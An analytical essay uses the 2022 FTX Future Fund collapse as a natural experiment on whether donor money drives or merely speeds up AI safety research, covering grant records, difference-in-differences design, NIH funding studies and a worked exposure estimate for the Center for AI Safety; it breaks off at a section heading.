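# What the 2022 FTX Future Fund collapse shows about AI safety's dependence on funding

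## The Future Fund and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund was a grant programme for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, the research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It opened in February 2022 and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the main source of its donors' wealth, went bankrupt. By then it had promised well over $100 million. The field lost a large donor in about ten days, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work being funded. The case is therefore useful for studying whether donors' money causes AI safety work to exist or only makes it happen sooner and on a larger scale, which is otherwise hard to determine.

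### FTX, Alameda and the FTX Foundation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in December 2022, and its *Complaint* (2022) gives a detailed early account of FTX and Alameda Research. Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang started Alameda, which traded cryptocurrency for its own profit, in October 2017. They founded FTX with Nishad Singh, and it opened in May 2019 as an exchange where customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency and traded with one another. Caroline Ellison became joint head of Alameda in October 2021 and its sole head in August 2022.

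Bankman-Fried told investors that FTX treated Alameda like any other customer. But the SEC alleged that FTX customers had sent billions of dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and that FTX's software let Alameda, alone among customers, run its account far below zero. When cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in May 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, and Alameda repaid some of them with FTX customers' money. So through most of the Future Fund's short life, the fortune behind it was in serious trouble.

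These were allegations in 2022, but a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year. In a 2024 press release, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, the U.S. Department of Justice put the theft from customers at more than $8 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (AP, 2026).

The FTX Foundation was FTX's charitable arm. According to the EA Forum, the online discussion board of the effective altruism movement, the foundation was created in February 2021. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor, and said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away. When the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced its launch, it named him as the foundation's main donor and Ellison, Wang and Singh as major contributors. The last three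 also formed the foundation's board, according to a New York Times article that the Khaleej Times reprinted.

The foundation had no endowment. Bankman-Fried told the Times in October 2022 that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because too little of his wealth was in cash. If the transfers stopped, the foundation would have nothing comparable to the endowment that can keep a foundation running after its founder's business fails.

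### What the Fund set out to test

Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund. He had previously worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest AI safety funder of the period. His colleagues at launch were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism who was an unpaid adviser. Avital Balwit had joined by June. In May, Beckstead said that about five people worked at the foundation and called the arrangement "a bit shoestring" (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*).

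This handful of people planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said they could manage up to $1 billion, so their stated aim for the first year was to find out which methods of giving would still work at a much larger scale. They tried three methods, and the FTX Future Fund (2022) published results for each in June. The averages below are calculated from its figures, and the amounts do not quite add up because the Fund rounded them.

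| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69, from over 1,700 applications | about $26M | about $380,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M |
| All | 262 | about $132M | about $500,000 |

A regrant was a grant chosen by an outside person, called a regrantor, to whom the Fund had given a budget. The idea was that a large group of well-connected people would know of promising projects that a small office would miss. The Fund began with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, 2022). By April it had more than 100, some with budgets as low as $100,000, and had set aside over $100 million for them. Staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually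 answered within 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had made no grant by June, while some had spent their whole budget and received more.

The open call ran from 28 February to 21 March. The results slightly disappointed the staff, who had hoped for founders from outside their usual circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read a book about existential risk. Most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already in the field. Reading 1,700 applications also took about twice as long as they had hoped, and in June they had no plans for another round in the next few months.

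Staff-led grants were the conventional part of the fund's grantmaking, in which Beckstead's team funded projects it had heard about and liked. These 25 grants and investments made up less than a tenth of the total by number but more than half by value. The two largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The third largest was a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a vaccine company.

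In its June update, the Fund also guessed at how much difference its money had made. Staff had expected that the best staff-led projects "would largely get funded anyway", and by June they had seen no reason to change their minds. They thought most of the regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. If they were right, the biggest grants may have been the easiest for other donors to replace, though I would not rely heavily on this.

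The staff were only four months into the experiment. One donor may be familiar with a project that another has not heard of.

The 41 largest grants and investments, each $500,000 or more, totaled $109 million. The 119 smallest, each under $50,000, totaled about $2 million, though a grant that size could be most of a year's income for a student or independent researcher. AI, one of eleven areas funded, received about $20 million of the $132 million.

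### How much the Fund had promised by the end

The totals for autumn 2022 are less clear than those for June. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, gives the Fund's own figure of $160 million awarded by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (ChainCatcher, 2022), a brief item from a cryptocurrency news site, also gives $160 million, but as the total for staff commitments alone, and adds more than $50 million in regrants. The June totals, about $100 million without regrants and $132 million with them, are consistent with either reading. It is safest to say that the Fund had committed at least $160 million and perhaps $210 million.

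However, the Future Fund did not pay out everything it committed. The New York Times reported that the whole foundation claimed in October to have given away $140 million, of which $90 million went through the Future Fund. The $90 million is less than the Fund's June total, so it probably reflects a narrower count, perhaps of money already sent, but the Times could not establish how much had reached recipients. Some commitments never became grants. Kahn lists a $7.5 million pledge to Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, but its founder, Max Roser, told him that the trustees had looked into the offer and turned it down.

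### Evaluation and interpretability in 2022

Two kinds of AI safety research matter especially for what follows, because both were young when the money disappeared.

Evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping a user break into a computer system or deceiving the people supervising it. In 2022 developers mostly measured general skill and looked for offensive or false answers. Only a few small teams were starting to test for abilities that might lead to catastrophe, and no government yet had an AI safety institute to run such tests.

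Interpretability is research into how a neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's numerical values automatically, so engineers can inspect every value and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. By 2022 researchers had traced some individual computations in image-recognition networks and small language models, but they could explain very little of how the largest networks worked.

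### November 2022, day by day

The trouble became public on 2 November, when CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Alameda had also used FTT as collateral for its loans from FTX. If the token's price fell, the debt would have little backing.

On Sunday 6 November, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, then worth more than $500 million. FTX customers began to withdraw their money. On Monday, Bankman-Fried tweeted that FTX was fine and did not invest customers' assets, but he later deleted the tweet. According to the *Timeline of FTX collapse*, FTX had more withdrawals that Monday than on any other day in its history.

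FTX stopped withdrawals on Tuesday 8 November, and FTT lost about 80% of its value. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy the exchange, then backed out on Wednesday after examining it. Bankman-Fried was looking for investors to cover a shortfall of about $8 billion. The SEC alleged that on that Wednesday Ellison told Alameda's employees that she, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh had known Alameda was using FTX customers' money. The Future Fund had named these four as its donors at its launch.

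On Thursday 10 November, a regulator in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, froze company assets. That night Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill resigned together from the Future Fund. In an open letter, they told grantees that the Fund probably could not honour many of its commitments and said they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the businesses behind it. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early on Friday morning that it had happened on Thursday.

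Bankman-Fried resigned on Friday 11 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy that morning (Morris 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). It filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which puts a company's dealings with its creditors under court supervision. Alameda and many affiliates also filed. The SEC put the number of companies at about 100, while Blockworks' *FTX Bankrupt, Hacked, Investigated* put it at more than 130. On Saturday hackers took much of the cryptocurrency that FTX had left.

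### Four ways to lose money or standing

The most obvious loss was promised grant money that never arrived. Donors often pay large grants in instalments, so a project could have hired people in expectation of money it had not yet received. One grant paid in instalments was $5 million for ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, although it came from Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried charity separate from the Future Fund. ProPublica had received a third in February 2022 and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024. Within days of the bankruptcy, the charity told ProPublica that the remaining two-thirds were on hold.

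Grants already paid out were also at risk. The bankrupt companies, known together as the FTX estate, had to collect what they could for creditors, and bankruptcy law sometimes allows them to recover money a bankrupt donor has already paid out, which is called a clawback. By 14 November, Beaty and Gamboa were reporting that donations already received were in doubt. A cautious grantee might therefore stop spending its grant long before anyone asked for it back, even if it ultimately kept the money.

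Other grantees lost renewals they had expected. The Rajalakshmi Children Foundation had counted on several years of support from the Future Fund and had to look for other donors, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*. Such hopes were reasonable because the Fund's staff wanted projects to start small and grow quickly once they showed results. The staff also paid regrantors partly according to whether the Fund later backed the projects they had seeded. This loss doesn't appear in any list of grants, but it may well have been the largest of the four. Bankman-Fried had said he would give away most of his fortune within 10 to 20 years, and Forbes and Bloomberg had put that fortune at $24 billion earlier in 2022.

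Finally, the collapse damaged reputations, and this damage could reach organisations that had never taken FTX money. Devex found some recipients distancing themselves from FTX or cutting ties entirely. The Centre for Effective Altruism hired a crisis communications firm, and MacAskill wrote publicly of his shame that goodwill towards his ideas might have helped to hide a fraud. An AI safety group with close ties to the movement had reason to worry that new donors, employers or officials would avoid it. The Centre had listed the loss of major donors and damage to its reputation as separate risks in its filings with the British charity regulator, but FTX's failure caused both in the same week.

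## How a sudden loss of funding can test dependence

Donors try to pick projects that will succeed, which makes it hard to tell what effect their money has. When a funded project does well, the grant may have helped, or the donor may have picked a project that would have done well anyway. Comparing funded projects with rejected ones doesn't show which explanation is right, because the donor thought the rejected ones were worse to begin with.

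One way round this problem is to use a natural experiment, an outside event that changes funding for some projects and not others for reasons unrelated to their quality. Researchers can treat it a little like a trial in which a coin toss decided who lost money. FTX went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to the quality of the projects the Future Fund supported, but the case is weak on most of the other requirements for a good natural experiment.

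### Difference-in-differences

The standard method for analysing such events is difference-in-differences. A researcher chooses a measure of output, say papers per year, and records it before and after the event, both for the projects that lost money (the exposed group) and for similar projects that did not (the comparison group). The estimate is:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

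Suppose some research groups lose a donor and others keep theirs. The numbers here are invented and are the average number of papers per group per year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed groups | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Comparison groups | 8 | 11 | +3 |

The estimated effect is −1 − 3 = −4 papers a year. If the exposed groups had grown like the others, they would have reached 13 papers, so they lost nearly a third of their output. Looking only at the exposed groups would have put the loss at one paper, and comparing the two sets of groups only after the event would have put it at two, because neither method accounts for the field's growth.

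The estimate depends entirely on that "if", the assumption that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Economists call this parallel trends. The two groups can start at different levels of output, as they do in the example. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the event, but they can check whether the groups' output was already diverging in earlier years. If the exposed groups had been on course to add only one paper while the comparison groups added three, two of the four missing papers would have been missing even without the event.

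The event must also not affect the comparison group. Suppose the exposed groups, after losing their donor, won grants that would otherwise have gone to the comparison groups, and that the comparison groups would have reached 12 papers with that money. The exposed groups' true loss is then five papers, but the formula still gives four. The estimate also omits the paper that each comparison group lost.

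### What each hypothesis predicts

Funding drove the work if nobody would have done it without the money, and accelerated it if somebody would have done it later or on a smaller scale. Losing the money should affect output differently in these two cases. The numbers in the next table are also invented. Each is the gap between what the exposed groups produced in a year and what they would have produced with the money.

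| What the money did | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove the work | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Made it happen sooner | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Made it larger | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real data would be harder to interpret because papers take time to write. The first year might reveal little about the money's effect, and researchers who stopped collecting data after a year could easily mistake a delay for a permanent loss.

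Averages also leave out how the losses are distributed. Average output falls by the same amount if half the groups close or if every group shrinks by half, but closures may end whole lines of research, while shrinking may only slow them down. Telling these cases apart requires following individual projects and looking beyond the exposed groups. If a laboratory closes and a rival publishes the same result two years later, the laboratory depended on the money, but the research was only delayed.

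Losing funding also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of receiving it. The FTX Future Fund described a Berkeley law student, Braden Leach, whose offer from a law firm was about to expire. A regrantor who liked his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention recommended a grant for biosecurity work. The Fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach accepted. By the Fund's account, the money changed his career. But someone who has changed careers may not go back when the money is withdrawn. Similarly, a project could have needed FTX money to start but no longer needed it by November, in which case its survival would not show whether the original grant mattered.

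Replacement funding can make a project look less dependent on money than it is. A project with a budget of $1 million a year might have expected $400,000 (40%) of it from FTX. If another donor gives $300,000 after FTX fails, the project's income falls by only 10%. If its output then holds up, we learn that it could cope with a 10% cut, but not what it would have done with 40% less. The new grant shows that more than one donor was willing to fund the project, so it did not depend on FTX specifically, but it may still depend entirely on money.

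A proper test of dependence has to measure each project's income from all sources, month by month if possible. Even a project that recovers all its funding may have spent half a year writing applications or lost a researcher who couldn't wait.

### Where the FTX case falls short

The cause of the FTX collapse makes it a good test of dependence, since the fraud had nothing to do with any grantee's research. The collapse was also quick, giving Future Fund grantees about a week's warning at best. When a government plans a budget cut, laboratories can save or apply elsewhere beforehand, which makes it harder to separate the periods before and after the cut.

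The choice of grantees is a bigger problem, because they were far from a random sample of AI safety projects. Staff and regrantors chose them, often from among people they knew, and staff turned down nearly everyone who answered the open call. Difference-in-differences can account for stable differences between groups, such as size or quality, but its estimate is biased if the groups would have followed different trends anyway. Here the likely biases run in opposite directions. The Fund looked for projects that could grow very fast, so its grantees might have outgrown the comparison group had FTX survived, and the method would then understate their loss. But new projects fail more often than old ones, with or without a donor, and those failures would make the loss look too large.

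Some grantees started their projects with Future Fund money. A project that began this way in May 2022 has no earlier output to compare with, so nobody can check whether it was on the same trend as other projects.

There is probably no comparison group that was unaffected by the collapse. AI safety had few large donors in 2022. The Fund's staff had half expected their open call to draw much the same applications as other effective altruist funders were receiving, though some turned out to be new. After November, projects that had lost FTX money competed for grants with projects that had never had any. In the extreme case, if the remaining donors spread the loss evenly over everyone, both groups would shrink by the same amount, and the formula would return zero even though the field had lost a great deal. The damage to effective altruism's reputation also affected both groups, and fear of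 clawbacks could hold back a grantee that had already received all its money.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any measurement of AI safety work after FTX's collapse also includes the effects of ChatGPT. Subtracting the change in a comparison group would remove those effects if ChatGPT had helped every group equally, but that seems unlikely. In 2023, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities had a much easier case to make to donors than a team doing abstract mathematics. Using biosecurity projects as the comparison group would make the problem worse, since the new interest in AI would help only the AI safety projects.

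Small projects are also hard to track because they can close without any record. Many of the Fund's grants were small and went to students and independent researchers. An organisation with staff and a website usually announces that it is shutting, but a person who leaves AI safety for a software job does not. Suppose that 40 of 100 such projects ended and only 10 of the endings left a trace. Anyone counting afterwards would find 60 survivors and 10 closures and report a survival rate of 86%, when the true rate was 60%. This error makes the field look more independent of FTX than it was.

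Even with perfect records, a comparison could detect only a large effect, because the Fund had made just 76 AI grants by June, of very different sizes and for very different purposes. It is also hard to establish how heavily each project relied on FTX. The files from the first open call may not show this, since the Fund's staff would have considered asking applicants for more detail about their existing funding and their applications elsewhere if they had run another.

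Comparing FTX's grantees with each other would be somewhat fairer than comparing them with everyone else. By 11 November, some had received all their money and others were still waiting for a payment, a difference that must have depended partly on chance timing. Comparing these two groups would remove much of the selection problem, because the Fund had picked both. The threat of clawbacks and competition for replacement money would still complicate the comparison, and the groups might differ in grant size, since large grants were probably more likely to be paid in instalments.

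### The Fund's own randomisation

The Future Fund decided partly at random which outsiders became regrantors, who had budgets, and which became grant recommenders, who did not. It wanted to try several versions of the programme and hoped to avoid bad feeling over who had received a budget. Recommenders could send in proposals on a short form, and staff gave their judgement some weight. The June update gives the number of recommenders as more than 50 in one place and more than 60 in another.

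This arrangement could show whether giving well-connected people a budget turns up better projects than asking them for tips, but that is a question about how donors should work and bears on dependence only indirectly. Chance put more FTX money within reach of some people's friends and colleagues than others', and the bankruptcy then took it away. A researcher who knew which names the Fund had randomised could compare what happened in those circles afterwards. However, the regrantors were largely anonymous, and when a commenter asked for a list, others replied that publishing one would overwhelm the regrantors with requests.

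On 1 July 2022, another commenter, Parker Whitfill, asked under the Future Fund (2022) update how much causal analysis the Fund was planning. He proposed three designs, including regression discontinuity, which relies on a cut-off score. If a donor funds every application that scores 70 or more, those scoring 69 and 71 are nearly equal in merit, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money.

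The Fund's figures suggest that this would have been hard to apply. First reviewers gave 20% of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the Fund accepted 18% of those, or about 60 of the 69 applications funded in the whole open call. A good first score was therefore close to necessary but far from sufficient. Most of the decisions depended on later discussion, so a researcher would need a record of final scores or votes.

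Whitfill also compared regrantors to judges. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and economists can estimate the effects of leniency. The analogy is imperfect because regrantors looked for projects in their own circles, and a generous regrantor may have known quite different people from a cautious one.

His remaining suggestion was to decide some grants by lottery. This is the cleanest design and the only one that would have required the Fund to change how it made decisions.

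Any of these plans would have required someone to assess the applications a few years later, including the ones the Fund had turned down. Nobody from the Fund answered Whitfill in the thread. Staff had intended to review regranting more systematically when the trial ended in the autumn, but they resigned on 10 November, when many of the projects were only months old.

### When one project loses a grant

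The data on American science funding are much better. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, scores applications and mostly funds the best-scoring ones. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, uses these scores to compare scientists who narrowly won a standard research grant with those who narrowly missed one. The grants were worth about $1.7 million each. Winning one led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%.

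*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as evidence that NIH money increases both the number and the quality of publications. It does, but one more paper is a small return on $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation was that scientists good enough to come close to winning an NIH grant could often raise money elsewhere. If they are right, the 7% measures the value of winning this particular grant, and we can infer little from it about what would happen to a scientist with no grant at all.

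A 2026 UK study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found something similar among younger researchers. It compared winners and losers of an early-career award, giving more weight to losers whose records resembled the winners'. The winners did not publish significantly more, and other scientists did not cite them more often. They did later raise more research money, about 0.6 standard deviations more in total and 1.2 more for projects they led themselves.

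Weighting can't correct for qualities that nobody recorded, so this design is weaker than a comparison around a cut-off. But unrecorded talent would normally make the award look more effective than it was, and the winners still published no more than the others. The award seems to have acted partly as a credential that helped winners raise money from later donors. A Future Fund grant might have done the same for an unknown researcher until November 2022, when FTX collapsed and the association became awkward.

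Publication counts leave out people who stop doing research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) tracks them using US tax and earnings records linked to university payrolls. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare people in laboratories where late NIH money left a funding gap of more than 30 days with people whose funding continued.

For people in laboratories with only one main NIH grant, the funding gap raised the probability of not working in the US by three percentage points. This was a 40% increase, which implies that about 7.5% would not have been working in the US anyway. The gap had no effect in laboratories with several grants. Tham and colleagues also distinguished people who left a little earlier than they otherwise would have from people who left for good, much like the distinction between funding that speeds up work and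 funding that makes it happen. About half of those the gap pushed out of work in the US appear to have left the country permanently.

These results matter more for the FTX case than Jacob and Lefgren's, because the laboratories' money was only late. A laboratory head can often bridge a gap of a few months, but a junior researcher on a short contract may not be able to wait. A history that followed only the laboratories would show that they survived, but could miss the junior researchers who left. The contrast between laboratories with one grant and those with several is also the best reason to measure exposure project by project. An independent researcher living on a single Future Fund grant was at least as exposed as a one-grant laboratory, while an organisation with four donors might have had only a difficult few months.

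### When a whole field loses money

Scientists who narrowly miss a grant look for other money in a normal year, when most of their rivals are not desperate, but FTX's grantees all started looking in the same week. Babina and colleagues examined the nearest well-measured equivalent, a funding cut that hits a whole field at once.

The study used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, and of everyone paid from those grants, to follow about 18,000 people. Its natural experiment was a sudden, temporary fall of at least 40% in total federal funding for a narrow field, such as research on cardiovascular disease. It compared researchers in fields that had suffered such a cut with those in fields that never had, while allowing for good and bad years in each university department. Before the cuts, the two groups' results followed similar trends, which supports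 the assumption that they would have continued to do so without the cuts.

After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% less. The missing papers were disproportionately basic research and frequently cited work. The chance that a researcher would found a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level, with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers affected most. Patenting roughly doubled, but the additional patents tended to be of lower quality.

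Replacement money from private sources helps explain the rise in patents. In fields that had any private funding, researchers' private income rose by 29%, and their total income fell by only 14%. Companies that pay for university research usually want rights over the results. Of the patents that went to private firms, more than 40% belonged to the company that had paid for the research, compared with 1.6% if patents and funders had been matched at random. The replacement money therefore let many of the researchers continue their work, but it also changed what they produced.

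Publications fell 15% and income fell 14%, but the source of the money changed along with the amount, so the study can't show that research output tracks money almost exactly. It does suggest that a partial rescue still leaves a real loss, and that the loss can be lasting, since the effects on individual researchers persisted after the cuts ended.

The results also depended on when researchers had last won a grant. Those without a recent award when the cut came were the ones who suffered, because they were the most likely to need new money soon. This is consistent with the reduced supply of money being the cause, and it supports comparing Future Fund grantees who had been paid with those who had not.

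Unlike in these cases, fraud brought down the Picower and JEHT foundations, two American grantmakers that closed after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in December 2008. As with FTX, the cause had nothing to do with the merits of the projects they supported. Their grantees had to look for new donors during a financial crisis, when other foundations were losing money too, which would make the grantees look more dependent on the lost donor than they were in normal conditions. ChatGPT's release around the time of FTX's collapse probably had the opposite effect for AI safety groups, by making new donors easier to find.

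### The 2025 US grant terminations

The largest recent loss of research funding came in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled grants across American science. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,291 NIH grants terminated between February and August, worth $5.08 billion in total. The NIH withdrew $2.45 billion of this. The recipients had already spent the rest, often on work they then could not finish.

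The NIH grant terminations have the opposite weakness to FTX as a natural experiment. They were huge in scale and are well documented, but officials chose their targets. They cancelled grants on topics such as diversity and gender, and cut funding at some universities to put pressure on them, as CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) describes. A researcher on health inequality who lost a grant in 2025 also faced a government hostile to the subject, so either the lost funding or that hostility could explain a later fall in output.

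It isn't clear who lost money in the 2025 grant terminations. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that some of them were discriminatory, and a subset of the grants was restored. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, a study of grants to doctoral students, uses a volunteer database called Grant Witness, which sorts grants into five categories, including "frozen" and "possibly reinstated". Scientists who kept their grants are a weak comparison group, because they also had to plan for losing them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed science cuts for 2026, but that the administration proposed deep cuts again in its next budget request, including 55% from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

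Most of the early studies therefore count disruptions without estimating their effects. AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025) reports that a study in JAMA Internal Medicine found that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded clinical trials lost funding. Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025) quotes study co-author Anupam Jena on the broken commitment to the people enrolled. Interrupting a trial can do harm that later money can't repair, because patients who miss months of treatment or measurement can't go back and supply the data. AI safety research rarely loses data this way, but the breakup of a team is an equivalent loss.

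Oliveira and colleagues conclude that early-career researchers suffered disproportionately, but their data cover only the cancelled grants, so they can't show what share of all early-career grants survived. By one of their measures, senior scientists did worse, with professors losing about half the value of their cancelled awards and assistant professors about a third. The better reason to worry about early-career researchers is that they tend to have one grant and no reserves, and Tham and colleagues found the damage among researchers in that position. Oliveira and colleagues also estimate the lost economic output at about $6.3 billion by multiplying the cancelled money by a standard figure for the return on NIH spending. They acknowledge that this is a benchmark and that their data can't establish what the terminations caused.

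Surveys give a more alarming picture. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked young scientists about their plans. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had expected to six months earlier. These answers are only intentions, and the earlier ones were recalled from memory. A frightened postdoctoral researcher may say she is leaving and still be in the lab two years later. Tax records will eventually show how many left.

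Simple counts of papers are no more reliable. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes GenderMag, a project that lost two NSF grants in 2025, weeks after the agency had approved its latest annual report. It also reports that publications on diversity in software engineering fell by about 10%, from roughly 36,700 in 2024 to 33,000 in 2025. These figures come from Google Scholar and have no comparison group. Since papers published in 2025 often describe earlier research, much of the fall may reflect what authors chose to write about rather than what they could afford to study.

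*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, which appeared without the long delays of journals. In early 2025, the press published lists of words that federal agencies were using to screen grants. The paper compares economists at American universities that drew an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with economists at universities that relied on it less.

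At the more dependent universities, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, so the change went beyond word choice. The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal money, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves. The estimate is somewhat fragile, because the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified each author only by their own university.

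But they found no fall in the number of papers that was specific to the more dependent universities. A researcher who had only counted papers would have wrongly concluded that the pressure on funding did nothing. Someone studying AI safety could make the same mistake. A group could replace its FTX money by taking up whatever its new donor preferred, and publish as much as before while no longer doing the work that the Future Fund had paid for.

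## Grant records: who was exposed, and by how much

To measure what AI safety lost, we need to know how much FTX money each project had and how that compared with its budget. The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 update is the most reliable starting point, because staff compiled it from their own records while the Fund was still running. They counted 76 AI grants and investments, worth about $20 million of the $132 million total. We calculated the last two columns below from the Fund's rounded figures, which again don't quite add up.

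| Channel | AI grants | AI amount | Share of the channel's money | Average AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 60 | $11M | 35% | $183,000 |
| Open call | 15 | $5M | 19% | $333,000 |
| Staff-led | 1 | $5M | 7% | $5M |
| All | 76 | $20M | 15% | $263,000 |

Regrantors put about a third of their money into AI, while Beckstead's team put in about 7%. As a result, regrantors supplied more than half of the Fund's AI money, though they handed out less than a quarter of its money overall.

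Two grants made up half of the AI total. One was the only staff-led grant, and the other was a $5 million regrant to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The remaining 74 grants totaled about $10 million, averaging roughly $135,000 each.

### Why later totals are higher

Some accounts put the Fund's AI safety money at about $30 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the New York Times for that figure and for the more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. FTX's investment in Anthropic, an AI developer, accounts for $500 million of the larger figure, and the remainder is roughly the same $30 million.

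*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the Future Fund's grants database to estimate that the Fund gave $32 million to AI safety from February to August 2022. The estimate leaves out donations made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of those made in the last three months before the bankruptcy.

Different end dates probably explain most of the gap between $20 million and $30 million. The Fund's own figures stop in mid-June, but regranting was due to run until the end of September. If regrants had passed $50 million by the autumn, as ChainCatcher's figures suggest, regrantors committed at least $19 million more after June. If AI received its usual third, that would add nearly $7 million. Staff also had about $25 million of other grants almost ready in June. So $30 million is a believable total for the Fund's whole life, but it includes promises as well as payments.

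In late July, the Fund's public lists held 112 entries worth about $91 million. Judging by their descriptions, 34 of these, worth $13.7 million, were for AI work. That is much less than the $32 million estimate, which must therefore include entries the Fund added later, use a broader definition of AI safety, or both.

The lists also omit some of the most important recipients, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and training non-profit in San Francisco, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had just begun testing AI models. The staff-led AI grant of about $5 million is missing too. The dates suggest it may have been part of CAIS's money, but there is no way to confirm that from the lists.

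Small grants are the hardest to trace. The Fund had made 110 regrants of under $50,000 by mid-June, but only 13 of that size were on the July lists. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes a regrant its author received to find or train research analysts, and that grant isn't on the lists either. The lists also omit several large regrants. The Fund had made 11 of $500,000 or more by June, worth $23 million, but the lists name only five, worth $9.5 million. Anyone who uses the lists to decide whom to follow up with will miss most of the students and independent researchers, and some large projects.

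An entry on the lists records a decision to fund a project. It doesn't show whether or when FTX paid, and some entries give only a maximum, such as "up to $490k" for one summer course. Tax filings and court records are better evidence of payment, but they cover few recipients.

### A worked example

CAIS is the best case to calculate in full because both its FTX money and its spending are on record. FTX's new management told the bankruptcy court that the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*, from PYMNTS, reports that the payments came between May and September. Intellispect, a site that reproduces American charities' tax filings, lists CAIS's total spending for 2022 as $816,760.

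Exposure is the FTX money a project stood to lose or repay, as a share of its yearly budget:

exposure = $6,500,000 ÷ $816,760 ≈ 8.0, or 800%

This is too high, because CAIS was formed in April and the filing covers only about nine months of work. Scaling its spending up to a full year gives:

yearly budget = $816,760 × 12 ÷ 9 ≈ $1.09 million

exposure = $6.5 million ÷ $1.09 million ≈ 6.0, or 600%

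An exposure above 100% means the donor had paid for more than a year's work in advance. FTX's money could have covered CAIS's spending for six years at the 2022 rate, although CAIS was a new organisation with five employees and presumably planned to grow.

The filing also shows that CAIS had little other money. It received $6,658,500 in contributions that year, of which at most $158,500 came from donors other than FTX. Even if CAIS spent that $158,500 first, FTX paid for about 80% of its work in 2022. That work included a new fellowship for philosophers and a workshop that drew more than 140 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

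CAIS had already received the $6.5 million by November 2022, so its main danger was having to give it back. It ended the year with $5.9 million in cash, which would have covered about 91% of an immediate repayment and left nothing for salaries. Only $1,560 of its net assets was free of donors' restrictions.

### How the main recipients compare

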